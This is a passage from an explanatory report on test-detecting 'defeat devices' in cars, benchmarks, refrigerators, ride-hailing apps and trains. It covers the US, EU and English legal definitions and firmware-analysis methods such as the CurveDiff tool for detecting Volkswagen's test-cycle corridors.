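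The fifth and last of the planned fraud trials has since begun in Braunschweig, where four trials are now running in parallel. It has six defendants, and two of their lawyers called for acquittals on the first day. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports more than 150 court dates for this trial, up to December 2028, over thirteen years after Volkswagen's disclosure. The court has suspended the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, because of his health. He denies any criminal responsibility.

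### Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins

In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to expose defeat devices. Fiat Chrysler's diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups were among the vehicles that did badly. In 2022 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to mislead regulators and customers about them. That plea does not settle the separate European case of the Fiat 500X. Road tests of the 500X had shown high emissions and prompted an official investigation. Contag and colleagues then found a timer in its firmware that served as a defeat device, and believed they were the first to identify it publicly.

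The same researchers flagged 406 potential defeat devices in 926 firmware images. These were versions of the Volkswagen device across eight years of software, and one car model can account for many of them, so the figure does not mean 406 separate frauds.

Daimler settled with the United States and California in 2020 over diesel Mercedes-Benz vehicles, and denied the allegations. Cummins settled in 2024. In *Cummins Inc. Agrees to Pay a Record $1.675 Billion Civil Penalty*, the U.S. Department of Justice called the penalty the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The company also agreed to spend more than $325 million on remedies. Cummins had been one of the seven truck-engine makers that settled in 1998, and its new penalty was twenty times what all seven had paid together. The violations in both Cummins cases remain allegations.

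### Benchmarks and refrigerators

Outside the car industry the stakes are lower, but the arguments about what counts as cheating are much the same. Makers of computer hardware compete on benchmark scores, and a graphics driver or phone can easily recognise a benchmark by the program's name. In 2003 Futuremark, which published a popular graphics benchmark, accused Nvidia of writing drivers that detected it and skipped some of the drawing work. Within weeks the two companies issued a joint statement in which Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" and described the drivers' behaviour as an optimisation for one application.

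In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) treat reports of phones that ran at a special speed during benchmarks as similar to the emissions scandal. AnandTech's reviewers reported in 2013 that the graphics chip in one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran at 533 MHz in certain benchmarks and at no more than 480 MHz in games. Samsung replied that some of its own applications also used the higher speed and that it had not meant to exaggerate. In 2019 it settled an American class action over the phone's benchmark behaviour, paying owners without admitting wrongdoing.

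In 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes processor benchmarks, marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant. It had concluded that Intel's compiler contained a transformation based on prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data and of little use for anything else. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and good compilers look for patterns that they can speed up. SPEC's rules allow such optimisation if it also helps other programs. This criterion is more workable than intent, because an outsider can check whether a speed-up carries over to similar programs without knowing what Intel intended.

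LG's refrigerators most resemble the diesel cases because the test was official. In 2010, the Australian consumer group Choice found that two models switched to an energy-saving mode when room conditions resembled those in a test laboratory. Kitchens rarely matched those conditions, so buyers paid for more electricity than the energy label indicated. LG agreed to compensate owners.

### Officials and workshops as triggers

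The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers working without permission. Signs included accounts opened near government offices and payment cards linked to police credit unions. Officials it identified saw cars in the app that did not exist, or found that no driver would come. Uber at first defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and opponents setting traps for drivers. Days later it said it would no longer use Greyball against regulators.

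Greyball identified officials posing as customers, rather than a test cycle. This counts as test-conditional behaviour if an undercover ride is an official test. Keeping an inspection's route and timing secret would not have helped, because the software recognised the inspectors.

The Polish train maker Newag is a boundary case. In December 2023, three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector described code they had found in its Impuls trains. An independent workshop had hired them after trains it had serviced would not start. By their account, the software locked a train that had stood for some time at the map coordinates of a competitor's workshop. If they are right, the software responded to the train's location, and nobody was testing the train there. The code would then be similar to that in printers that do not accept another company's ink and in laptops that, as D'Argenio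 and colleagues mention, do not work with another company's charger. It would harm customers who want a cheaper repair. However, the same technique could be used to cheat on inspections if the code listed the coordinates of test laboratories instead of workshops.

The allegation against Newag is unproven. The company denies putting any such locks into its software and has suggested that others tampered with the trains. It sued the researchers and the workshop, and those suits were still pending at the end of 2024.

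### Who found them, and after how long

The record is reasonably clear on how five of the vehicle cases were discovered. The official test, run as published, exposed none of them. Government engineers working outside that test found the Cadillacs, the truck engines, and the American Jeeps and Rams. Outsiders who measured cars on the road found the other two, Volkswagen's and the Fiat 500X. Reverse engineering did not provide the first evidence in any of the five, but it revealed the mechanism in the 500X and much of the public detail about Volkswagen. No insider raised the first alarm either. The closest case was the tip about truck engines from a rival manufacturer, which presumably knew what an engine of that kind could do without cheating.

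The benchmark and refrigerator cases fit this pattern, because reviewers, a consumer group and the benchmarks' publishers caught them. Insiders and people who read the code matter more when something other than a test triggers the behavior. Current and former employees told The New York Times about Greyball, and the Polish researchers had only the trains' software to work from.

The Cadillacs' chip was in use for about two years before the EPA noticed. Volkswagen's American cars ran for about five years before the road measurements appeared, and roughly another year and a half before the company confessed. The charges in Germany go back to November 2006 and cover almost nine years. For the truck engines, the two sides disagree about when the EPA first knew, so any figure would depend on whose account is used.

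These numbers are small, and they exclude every device that nobody has detected. Road measurements detect emissions many times the limit on an ordinary drive, but a device that raised emissions by half, or only on rare occasions, would be much less likely to appear in this table. The durations are probably also too short, because a device that is still running has no end date.

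## Deciding whether a difference between test and use is unlawful

Volkswagen's acoustic condition is unlawful on any reading of American or European law, but most disputes concern engines with nothing like it. Their emission controls weaken when the air is colder, the altitude higher or the driving more aggressive than in the laboratory, and manufacturers say the engine needs this. American and European law describe such controls in almost the same words, but courts have drawn opposite conclusions from them, so the same car can be lawful in London and unlawful in Stuttgart.

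### The American definition

American rules for cars, in section 86.1803-01 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define a defeat device in two steps. They start with the auxiliary emission control device. The copy of the rules on CustomsMobile describes this as "any element of design" that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, gear or some other parameter in order to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate some part of the emission controls. A few lines of software can qualify, and having such a device is not in itself an offence.

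An auxiliary device becomes a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The parallel definition for heavy vehicles, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 86.004-2 Definitions*, uses the same words. Neither step mentions recognising a test or intending to deceive anyone. For cars, there are four exceptions:

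- The official test substantially includes the conditions in question, so the emission limit already governs what the engine does in them.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- Only emergency vehicles have the device, and they need it to keep their speed and power on a call when something goes wrong in the emission controls.

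Most arguments are about the second exception, which American law makes the manufacturer raise when it applies for a certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the application must describe every auxiliary device and justify in detail each one that makes the emission controls less effective. The EPA can reject a justification in light of currently available technology, and then refuse the certificate. A carmaker that leaves a device out of its application will find it hard to argue later that the engine needed it.

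The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1809–12 Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) allows the EPA to test a car in any conditions of normal use. If the agency investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that the design does not "unnecessarily reduce emission control effectiveness" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The rule for heavy engines in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, omits "unnecessarily", so any reduction counts unless an exception covers it.

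### The European definition

EU Regulation 715/2007 on vehicle emissions merges the two American steps into one. Article 3(10) defines a defeat device as an element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission controls. The element must also reduce the controls' effectiveness in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) recounts that the European Parliament had earlier proposed the phrase "typically arising in normal use", but the drafters adopted the American wording about reasonable expectation instead.

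Article 5(2) bans defeat devices, with three exceptions. Two, for engine starting and for conditions that the test already includes, match the American ones. The third is narrower than its American counterpart. It applies only if the device is needed both to protect the engine, rather than the vehicle, against damage or accident and for the vehicle's safe operation.

### Reduced effectiveness as the test

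The Court of Justice of the EU, whose rulings on EU law bind the courts of every member state, first interpreted these articles in December 2020. The case, *CLCV*, came from French criminal proceedings against an unnamed carmaker whose software recognised the approval test and opened the recirculation valve wider. An expert had found that if the valve had worked on the road as it did in the test, the cars would have emitted about half as much NOx, especially in town, but probably about 5 per cent more carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide.

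The court held that a device that detects the test in order to improve the car's results is a defeat device, even if the car occasionally performs as well on the road. It also read the engine-protection exception strictly. Clogging and ageing are foreseeable results of driving, so a carmaker cannot use them to justify a device. Only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard during driving can do so.

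*CLCV* left open how to treat a control that responds to the weather. Many diesels have a thermal window, a range of temperatures in which exhaust recirculation works fully. Outside the window, the software reduces or stops recirculation. There is a real engineering reason for this, because fuel is harder to ignite in cold air and recirculated exhaust makes it harder still. Daniel Carder of the West Virginia team accepted this in his expert evidence for car owners at the English trial. Soot and a sticky varnish can also build up in the valve and cooler. The dispute is over where the window should end and how abruptly.

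In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice considered Volkswagen software that kept exhaust gas recirculation fully working only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that this was a defeat device, whether or not the software could recognise a test, because normal use means real driving conditions in the EU, where colder weather and higher roads are normal. A manufacturer could still rely on the engine-protection exception, but only if no other technical solution could have averted the hazard when the authority approved the car, and not if the device would have to operate for most of the year. The court also held that the recirculation valve, its cooler and the particle filter are not part of the engine.

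Later judgments limited manufacturers' defences further. Volkswagen replaced its acoustic condition with software that cut recirculation by only 15 per cent between −9 and 11 °C. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe v Volkswagen*, the court counted even this as a defeat device and rejected high research costs and more frequent maintenance as excuses. *QB v Mercedes-Benz* (2023) requires member states to let buyers claim damages when a manufacturer was merely negligent. In *DS v Volkswagen* (2025), which concerned a temperature window starting at 12 °C, the court extended this right to damages to devices installed by a software update. It added that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by pleading an unavoidable mistake, even if an authority had approved the car.

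The main argument for this reading is that the regulation exists to reduce pollution on the road. If a carmaker could weaken the controls whenever laboratory conditions were absent, the ban would limit emissions only in the test. The wording gives some support too, because the purpose it mentions is changing the emission controls, not passing a test. A German administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein held in January 2024 that this mention of purpose does not refer to anyone's state of mind. When American drafters wanted a definition to include test recognition, they wrote it in. Their rule for off-road engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 89.107 Defeat devices*, refers to a device that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions".

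National courts have applied the EU judgments strictly. According to Cockerill's survey, the higher regional court in Stuttgart treats temperatures from −15 to 40 °C as normal. It ruled against a Mercedes whose temperature window extended down only to −10 °C and accepted one whose window ran from −60 to 55 °C.

### Purpose as the test

English courts may take EU judgments made after the end of 2020 into account but are not bound by them. The High Court in London used this freedom on 10 July 2026. About 1.6 million owners had brought claims, and the trial examined roughly 40 types of alleged device in 20 sample cars made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Nobody alleged that any of the cars had Volkswagen's device, and only about seven of the devices were alleged to recognise the test.

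The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a press summary, gives Cockerill's definition of a defeat device. Such a device detects at least one of the conditions that define the test, which can include the test's boundary. Its purpose, judged "objectively", must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test than at other times. Without the reference to a boundary, a device could fall outside the definition by recognising conditions close to the test instead of the test itself. The word "objectively" suggests that a court can infer the purpose from how the device works, without an engineer's admission. But the summary also refers to an "intention" to make the controls behave differently under test, so how much proof of intention a claimant needs is still open to argument.

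Cockerill accepted that *CLCV*, decided days before the cut-off, binds English courts. But she thought the Court of Justice had answered a narrow question about a device that detects the test to obtain approval. Its answer fits a definition limited to such devices. All sides at the trial also agreed that these cars did not have to meet the emission limits outside the test.

Cockerill was troubled that the owners' reading would ban even a device that cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10 °C. All or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels would then contain a prohibited device. Recirculation changes constantly even during the test, and only the average emissions have to stay below the limit, so a moment-to-moment comparison could hold a car to a stricter standard on the road than in the laboratory. The owners' reading also depends on knowing which conditions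 are normal. Four experts addressed that question over about a week of the trial, and they conceded that they lacked the driving data to answer it definitively. Cockerill doubted that lawmakers had intended anything so complicated.

She declined to follow *GSMB Invest* for three reasons. The Austrian court that referred the case had told the Court of Justice that diesels must pass a cold-start test at −7 °C, but the rules expressly exempt them. The parties in that case had conceded that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres were normal, but the carmakers in London disputed this. The Court of Justice had also reasoned as if the emission limits applied outside the test.

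The mistake about the cold-start test matters less than it first appears to. It affects whether driving below 15 °C counts as normal, but Cockerill herself put the lower end of normal driving at 3 °C, so even on her figures the Volkswagen software in *GSMB Invest* cut recirculation in normal conditions. The courts' actual disagreement is over whether a device has to be aimed at the test at all, and correcting the mistake does not settle that.

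The owners had warned that a narrow reading would turn Great Britain into a "defeat device Brexit Island". The Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in 'behemoth' diesel emissions litigation* reports that prominent claimant lawyers thought the judge had departed significantly from established EU case law. In *The diesel judgment* (2026), the campaign group Mums for Lungs blames the narrow definition for the outcome.

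### What the judge found in the cars

Cockerill dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, all but one against Mercedes, and all but one against Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën. *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, sets out the results by manufacturer.

The prohibited Mercedes device controlled the temperature of the engine coolant. According to the owners, it kept the coolant artificially cool, which lowered NOx and delayed other software from reducing recirculation. It worked only when the air was between 15 and 30 °C and the engine oil was no hotter than 61 °C, and a timer that ran just long enough for the test switched it off. Mercedes removed the device with an update in December 2015. When testers disabled it and ran the official cycle, NOx emissions did not change materially. It seems that a device can be unlawful on the purpose-based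 reading even if it has very little effect.

The judge objected to a special pattern of fuel injection in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. According to the owners, it switched on in the fast final part of the European test cycle, when seven readings matched at once. On the road, a cut-off and a timer limited it to two minutes per drive. Like Volkswagen's corridors, both devices relied on a combination of conditions that matched little besides the test.

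The owners also alleged, without success, that Ford, Renault and Nissan had set their cars' NOx traps to purge at the points in the test cycle where this would most help the result. The failure of this allegation suggests that English law still allows a carmaker to tune an engine to a known test, at least if the same settings apply whenever a driver meets the same conditions.

Cockerill also decided that, if a higher court preferred the broader reading, normal driving would cover only conditions that drivers meet commonly or regularly. She used weather and population data to set the range at 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to about 600 metres, and checked the result against the EU's first rules for testing cars on the road.

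The lower limit favours manufacturers. About 70 per cent of people in the EU live where the temperature falls below zero on more than 35 days a year, although often at night, when few people drive. Mercedes had told a contractor in 2011 to plan for −7 to 40 °C. The judge treated such company documents as irrelevant, partly because they also served other purposes.

Under this fallback reading, owners would have to prove the loss of effectiveness, usually with test data as well as analysis of the software, and the carmaker would have to prove that any exception applied. Most of the allegations would still fail. But each of the lead manufacturers, including the three that Cockerill cleared, would have sold cars with prohibited devices, so an appeal could change a great deal.

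The owners did establish that if a car contains a prohibited device, its owner can sue the manufacturer for damages under the emissions legislation, although claims for breach of contract will need fuller evidence. The court had listed a trial on compensation for October 2026. On 8 October, Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that Cockerill had refused the owners permission to appeal. They can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal. Clifford Chance reports that Mercedes and Stellantis had been considering their own appeals. The purpose-based definition binds the parties in all 13 groups of lawsuits unless a higher court overturns it.

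### One thermal window under three tests

Suppose a diesel car recirculates exhaust at the full rate when the air is between 15 and 33 °C. Below 15 °C, the rate falls linearly, reaching zero at −5 °C. On a 5 °C morning, the engine recirculates half as much exhaust as it would in the laboratory, where the air is between 20 and 30 °C. The manufacturer says the valve would otherwise clog with soot.

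In the United States, the software is an auxiliary device because it senses temperature. A 5 °C morning is normal, so the car has a defeat device unless an exception applies. The ordinary federal test takes place in warmer air, and the EPA's guideline for temperatures between its cold test and its ordinary one covers carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not NOx. The carmaker would therefore have to rely on the exception for protection against damage. The EPA would want to know whether the carmaker had described the window in its application, how much harm the soot would do, and whether a better cooler or a gentler slope was available. The software might pass if the carmaker had disclosed the window and had good evidence for it.

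In the EU, the temperature window is a defeat device for the same reason as the one in *GSMB Invest*, because it reduces recirculation in ordinary European weather. Evidence about soot would not justify it, since clogging is foreseeable, the valve is not part of the engine, and the air in much of the EU is colder than 15 °C for most of the year. An investigator would need to show that the software cuts recirculation below 15 °C and that NOx rises as a result.

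In England, the same window is probably lawful. It responds to temperature, which is one of the test's parameters, but it stays fully open down to five degrees below the test range and then closes gradually. That looks more like engine management than an attempt to recognise a test. One of the Nissans at the trial had full recirculation only between 17 and about 33 °C, measured at the air intake, and all the allegations against Nissan failed. A window that closed abruptly at 19 °C would be harder to defend, because it would follow the boundary of the test range.

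The result could change if the Court of Appeal adopted the broader reading. The stretch between 3 and 15 °C lies within Cockerill's range of normal driving. If owners' measurements proved that the controls worked less well there, the carmaker would need a justification, and under *CLCV* it could not rely on clogging. If the carmaker lowered the edge of the window from 15 to 3 °C, the cold end of the window would no longer be a prohibited device on Cockerill's fallback reading, but the Stuttgart court would still treat it as one.

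### Bans that reach beyond exhaust

Defeat-device rules in the United States and the EU apply only to emission controls, so they would not cover automatic braking that worked better on the test track than in traffic.

Euro 7, the EU's next emissions regulation, does not fill this gap. It applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026. It keeps the ban on defeat devices and adds rules against tampering with odometers and traction batteries as well as emission controls. It also limits particle emissions from brakes but does not regulate how well they stop the car.

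EU ecodesign rules cover the energy use and environmental performance of many household products, but not the safety of vehicles. The rules for refrigerators forbid a design that detects a test and automatically changes its performance to get a better result. The general ecodesign regulation of 2024 contains a similar ban for the products it covers. LG's refrigerators in Australia behaved in the way these rules prohibit. Because the rules are aimed at products that alter their behaviour for a test, they are closer to the English reading than to that of the Court of Justice. A manufacturer that merely tunes a product to the test can probably comply with them.

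Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on type approval, forbids manufacturers from designing vehicles, systems or components with strategies that alter the performance shown in test procedures, if the product then fails to comply in conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal operation. The ban covers safety systems such as brakes, steering and driver assistance as well as exhaust. In principle it also covers automated driving systems, which have their own approval rules.

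An investigator who relies on this ban must prove both that the product behaves differently in test and in use, and that it breaches a requirement in normal operation. The breach is straightforward to show if the requirement applies on every road. If the law sets the requirement only for the test, a manufacturer can argue that no requirement applied outside it, much as the carmakers in London argued about NOx.

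## Searching the code

Exhaust measurements can show that a car pollutes more outside the test than in it, but they rarely show why. Examining the software can reveal the reason, because the instruction or value that makes the engine control unit change its behaviour must be somewhere in the unit's memory. This evidence matters especially in England, where the High Court's definition of a defeat device depends on a function's purpose.

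### What an investigator needs

An investigator starts with a firmware image, a copy of the control unit's program and calibration. Contag and colleagues downloaded images dated 2012 to 2016 from erWin, a portal where Volkswagen offers official firmware to repair shops. They got older images from car tuners and kept only those whose release certificates gave a date and model. For the Fiat 500X, they bought a file that a tuning site sold as unmodified. The images from erWin don't name the cars they belong to, so the team looked up the part numbers in spare-parts catalogues, whose accuracy isn't guaranteed.

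A disassembler turns the image into processor instructions, but these refer to numbered memory addresses instead of named quantities. A symbol file supplies the names. The car industry's usual format is the A2L file, which calibration engineers use to find the values they need to set. For each address, it gives a name and a short description, often with the unit and the axes of any lookup table. Carmakers normally give these files only to people who develop, calibrate or maintain engines, but tuners trade them online, and Contag's team obtained some that way. Where they had no matching file, they worked from the binary code and what they had learned about similar units.

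The investigator also needs Bosch's function sheets, which show how the named quantities interact, and the calibration values, which can be found in the image using the symbol file. Someone with only the Fiat's function sheet would know that a timer existed, but not that it was set to 1,600 seconds.

Tuners alter engine software for a living, so files from them may not be original. Contag and colleagues confirmed that each A2L file matched its image. An official investigator can avoid much of this doubt by copying the firmware directly from a car in ordinary use. The software version also matters, because a workshop may have updated the car since its approval. Cockerill explains that before the English trial, experts had to restore earlier software and calibrations on the sample cars to find out how the cars had originally behaved.

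### Why the search is hard

The function sheets for one Volkswagen Passat control unit are 8,771 pages long, and those for the Fiat 500X are 12,547 pages long. Volkswagen's acoustic condition appears on page 3,102 and Fiat's timer on page 7,917. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for could read for months before reaching either.

Names are an unreliable guide to what software does. The A2L file describes Volkswagen's variable as the status of the acoustic condition, which sounds harmless. But the same file lists a table labelled "exhaust strategy" that has the acoustic variable as one of its axes. That is suspicious, although an engineer could reply that a quieter pattern of fuel injection also needs a different amount of air. Tracing every function that reads a variable is therefore more informative than searching for incriminating words.

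A car with a defeat device may also run the same program as a car without one. Cockerill describes the devices alleged in the English litigation as products of calibration, such as the choice of the temperature at which an emission control weakens or switches off. A thermal window that closes at 15 °C can use the same instructions as one that closes at −10 °C.

Legitimate engine software also responds constantly to the signals that a defeat device would use. To manage a cold engine, it needs the air temperature, the vehicle's speed and the time since the engine started. The Fiat's timer is one of about ten conditions in the homologation rules for purging the NOx catalyst. Others concern air, coolant and engine temperature, vehicle speed and the amount of fuel injected. Most of these have a plausible engineering purpose, and nothing in the structure of the code distinguishes the timer from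 them.

A suspicious condition in the code can affect emissions through several intermediate steps. In most of the sample cars at the English trial, the software controls exhaust recirculation indirectly, by setting a target for the mass of fresh air entering the engine. The control unit then moves the recirculation valve to meet that target. A higher target means less recirculation, so an investigator who looks only at the instructions that move the valve could miss the place where the calibration reduces recirculation.

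Even a complete account of the mechanism may leave its purpose uncertain. A firmware image doesn't show why engineers chose a threshold or which alternatives they rejected. An investigator has to infer the purpose from how closely the mechanism fits the test and whether it has any other use. Contag and colleagues argue that if software compares the car's progress with a published test cycle, the manufacturer would find it hard to deny that the software is checking for a test. A temperature threshold is much weaker evidence, because it could protect the engine, save fuel, exploit the test or do all three.

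### What no program can decide

Nobody can build an automatic checker that correctly reports, for every program, whether it contains a defeat device, although such a checker would remove most of these difficulties. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Reducing exhaust recirculation after somebody turns the steering wheel is one example.

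Suppose, as a simpler case, that a perfect checker could tell whether a program ever closes the recirculation valve. We could take any program that has nothing to do with engines, such as one that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and stops if it finds one, and add an instruction at the end that closes the valve. The combined program would close the valve only if the original program stops, so the checker would reveal whether the original program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

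Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to an engine control unit, because the unit's memory is finite and somebody could in principle examine all its possible states. But a single kilobyte has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this would be hopeless in practice.

Rice's theorem does not rule out checkers that sometimes return "possibly". A sound analysis never clears a program that has the behaviour in question, but it may flag programs without it. For example, it could trace every quantity that can influence the recirculation valve. If no path leads from the steering sensor to the valve, turning the wheel cannot affect recirculation on any trip. The same analysis would be much less useful for vehicle speed, which also influences the valve in cars that do not detect tests.

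Programs are also easier to analyze if engineers write them under restrictions, such as a fixed maximum number of repetitions for every loop. A regulator could make such restrictions a condition of approval. For software that already exists, searching for one known pattern is more practical.

### How CurveDiff finds Volkswagen's corridors

Contag and colleagues built a tool called CurveDiff to search for the corridors of time and distance that Volkswagen used to recognise test cycles. It examines the code without running it, because the team could not easily run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the control unit's processor. It doesn't need A2L files or names, so relabelling the acoustic condition would not hide it from the tool.

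CurveDiff first locates a routine that reads values from a curve. The firmware stores each curve as a few points, and the routine interpolates linearly between them. For example, it can return the greatest distance a corridor allows at a given time. The routine is part of the control unit's operating system and changes little between firmware images. Many legitimate functions also use it, so finding it only narrows the search.

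The tool then rewrites each function so that every variable receives its value in exactly one place. This makes it possible to trace a value back to its source and forward to everything that uses it. CurveDiff looks for two uses of the curve routine that meet three conditions:

- Both take the same input, which in Volkswagen's device is the time since the engine started.
- They read different curves.
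- Their results meet in the same check, which tests whether another value lies between them. In Volkswagen's device, that value is the distance covered.

CurveDiff extracts both curves from the image and checks that they are plausible limits on distance. Neither curve should ever fall, except near the end, where some corridors close to exclude every trip. CurveDiff records a corridor as deactivated if its lower limit is always the highest number the software can store and its upper limit is always zero.

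Published test cycles give the car's speed at each moment, so CurveDiff adds up the speed *v* over time to get the distance covered, *d*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *v*(*s*) d*s*. A cycle matches a corridor if *d*(*t*) stays between the lower and upper curves. CurveDiff ignores the last tenth of each cycle because some of Volkswagen's corridors end slightly early. A change of engine mode that late would probably have little effect on the test result.

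The team ran a further automatic check for code in which the acoustic variable can influence the functions that calculate exhaust recirculation, because finding a corridor does not show that it affects the exhaust. In one such function, the variable selects one of two rows in a table of settings. This has no effect if both rows hold the same values, so the team also needed the calibration to confirm an effect.

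### What the search found

The counts in the paper differ slightly. The abstract gives about 900 images, the introduction 926 and the evaluation 924. The last figure is the easiest to check, because the evaluation explains what happened to the rest:

| Stage | Firmware images |
|---|---|
| Submitted to CurveDiff | 963 |
| Stopped after seven minutes | 20 |
| Failed in the disassembler | 19 |
| Analysed successfully | 924 |
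| Potential defeat device found | 406 |
| At least one active corridor | 333 |
| Acoustic variable can affect recirculation | at least 268 |
| Calibration confirms that it affects the choice of settings | 247 |

Contag and colleagues do not explain the difference between the totals of 924 and 926, but the 406 images make up 44 per cent of either. The paper's detailed list covers only 363 of these images because the team did not know the model or release date of the others.

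The number of images with a working device is less certain than the headline figure suggests. In 73 of the 406 images, every corridor was deactivated. The paper doesn't say how many of the 247 images with a confirmed effect on the recirculation settings also had an active corridor, but it must be at least 174, since at most 73 of them had none. The number with a working device could be considerably higher, because the acoustic variable also affects functions this check did not cover, such as fuel injection.

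These figures don't show how common defeat devices were in cars on the road, because the team used whatever images it could get. They checked some of the results by hand but didn't report how often CurveDiff raised a false alarm or missed a device.

Firmware images released for several models between February and October 2016, after Volkswagen's disclosure, still contain corridors that match European test cycles. This does not show that the cars still behaved differently when tested, because a repair could have left the corridors in place and given the engine the same settings in both modes. An investigator would have to compare the settings or test the car to find out.

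CurveDiff took about 105 seconds on a typical firmware image. Contag and colleagues estimate that this is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. An authority could therefore screen every version of a carmaker's firmware overnight and test the suspicious ones in its laboratory.

### What CurveDiff would miss

The tool cannot find Fiat's timer because it compares the engine's running time with a fixed limit and uses no corridor. The researchers found the timer by reading the function sheets for the 500X after finding no sign of Volkswagen's device there. The timer would have been much harder to notice without Bosch's revealing labels for the two sets of purge rules.

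CurveDiff could also miss a corridor based on speed or torque instead of distance. It could miss a distance check spread over several functions too, because it analyses each function separately. Other devices might rely on room temperature or air pressure, which test rules standardise. No search of the firmware would find cheating that doesn't involve software, such as overinflating a car's tyres for the test. A neural network may contain no readable rule to search for.

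Contag and colleagues suggest tracing how sensor readings influence exhaust recirculation and other emission controls. This would cover many more designs, but it would also find the thousands of legitimate connections that make engine software hard to read. The investigator would still have to decide which connections have an engineering justification.

Large language models could help with that sorting by summarising disassembled functions, suggesting names for variables and listing the conditions that weaken an emission control. But a plausible summary can be wrong, and the list could omit an important condition. An investigator would need to check each suggestion against the program's instructions and calibration values, and could not treat an empty list as evidence that the car had no defeat device.

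### Who is allowed to look

Contag's team relied partly on files never meant for the public. Carmakers regard calibration values as trade secrets and may go to great lengths to protect them. According to the car owners in the English diesel litigation, the manufacturers had marked about 750,000 of 820,000 disclosed documents as confidential. They had also removed calibration values, graphs and, in many cases, table names from the public versions of the allegations. A reader could learn that a car allegedly changed its behaviour at some temperature, but not at which one.

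In July 2025, the judge ordered the carmakers to restore the missing details, holding in *Various Claimants -v- Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Stellantis and others* (Constable, 2025) that nobody could follow the technical allegations without them. The carmakers had argued that publication would help competitors because engineers build new software on old software. One witness for Peugeot-Citroën said that some functions were identical or very similar in old and current cars.

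Constable found this evidence too general because nobody had shown how a competitor could use the values in dispute, which came from cars that carmakers could no longer sell after September 2019. The carmakers had also argued that their calibrations were so specific to each vehicle that a finding about one might not apply to another. That was hard to reconcile with the claim that a competitor could easily reuse the values. Control units and firmware were already on sale through specialist websites and eBay, and the carmakers had not shown that this had harmed them.

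The ruling will be less useful to somebody investigating a new model. Constable applied a rule of thumb that commercial information normally loses its confidentiality after five years, and current calibrations are much younger than that. English law can also protect information that people can obtain only by skilled and time-consuming reverse engineering, even if the product is on public sale. But credible evidence of serious wrongdoing can override confidentiality, and Constable thought the allegations in this case met that standard.

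American copyright law can also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids people to break the technical locks on software, even in a car they own. Since 2015, temporary exemptions have allowed owners to break them for diagnosis and repair, and researchers to break them for good-faith security research. Looking for a defeat device doesn't clearly fall under either exemption, because the device is not a fault or a security weakness in the usual sense. An independent researcher should therefore get legal advice before extracting the firmware.

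Authorities have better access. American manufacturers must describe their auxiliary emission control devices when they apply for a certificate, and the EU's type-approval regulation of 2018 lets authorities see the software and algorithms they need for their work. But an authority that examines only the software the manufacturer supplies cannot be sure that customers' cars contain the same version, so it should compare that software with firmware taken from cars on the road.

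### Why the car still needs testing

Even with full access to the code, a court could not tell from it how much NOx leaves the exhaust pipe. Under its fallback reading, the High Court thought that desktop analysis, which relies on software and documents without running the car, would usually need supporting test data.

The conclusion makes sense because several steps separate a calibration value from the exhaust. A change in the air target affects recirculation, which affects combustion, and a catalyst may then remove some of the extra NOx. Experts at the trial disagreed about how directly the recirculation rate determines how much NOx the engine produces. The prohibited Mercedes coolant device also shows that code can be a misleading guide to emissions, since disabling the device barely changed NOx emissions in the official cycle.

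Testing has its own difficulties, and the court found none of the experts' methods for isolating the effect of one calibration on NOx entirely satisfactory. Code analysis can make a test much more informative because it shows when the car's behaviour should change. The Fiat's firmware is written to purge less often once the engine has run for 1,600 seconds, so a tester should keep measuring well past that point. Contag and colleagues report that their main findings from the Fiat's firmware agreed with test results from the German vehicle authority.

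## Measuring the product outside the official test

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen had not seen its software and were not looking for fraud. LSA Magazine (2016) reports that John German of the ICCT wanted American road measurements to help improve diesel emissions in Europe. The United States had the strictest limits in the world, and Volkswagen's diesels had always passed. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the ICCT asked West Virginia University to test two cars with urea systems and one with a NOx storage catalyst. The university received about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget it had proposed.

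### How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

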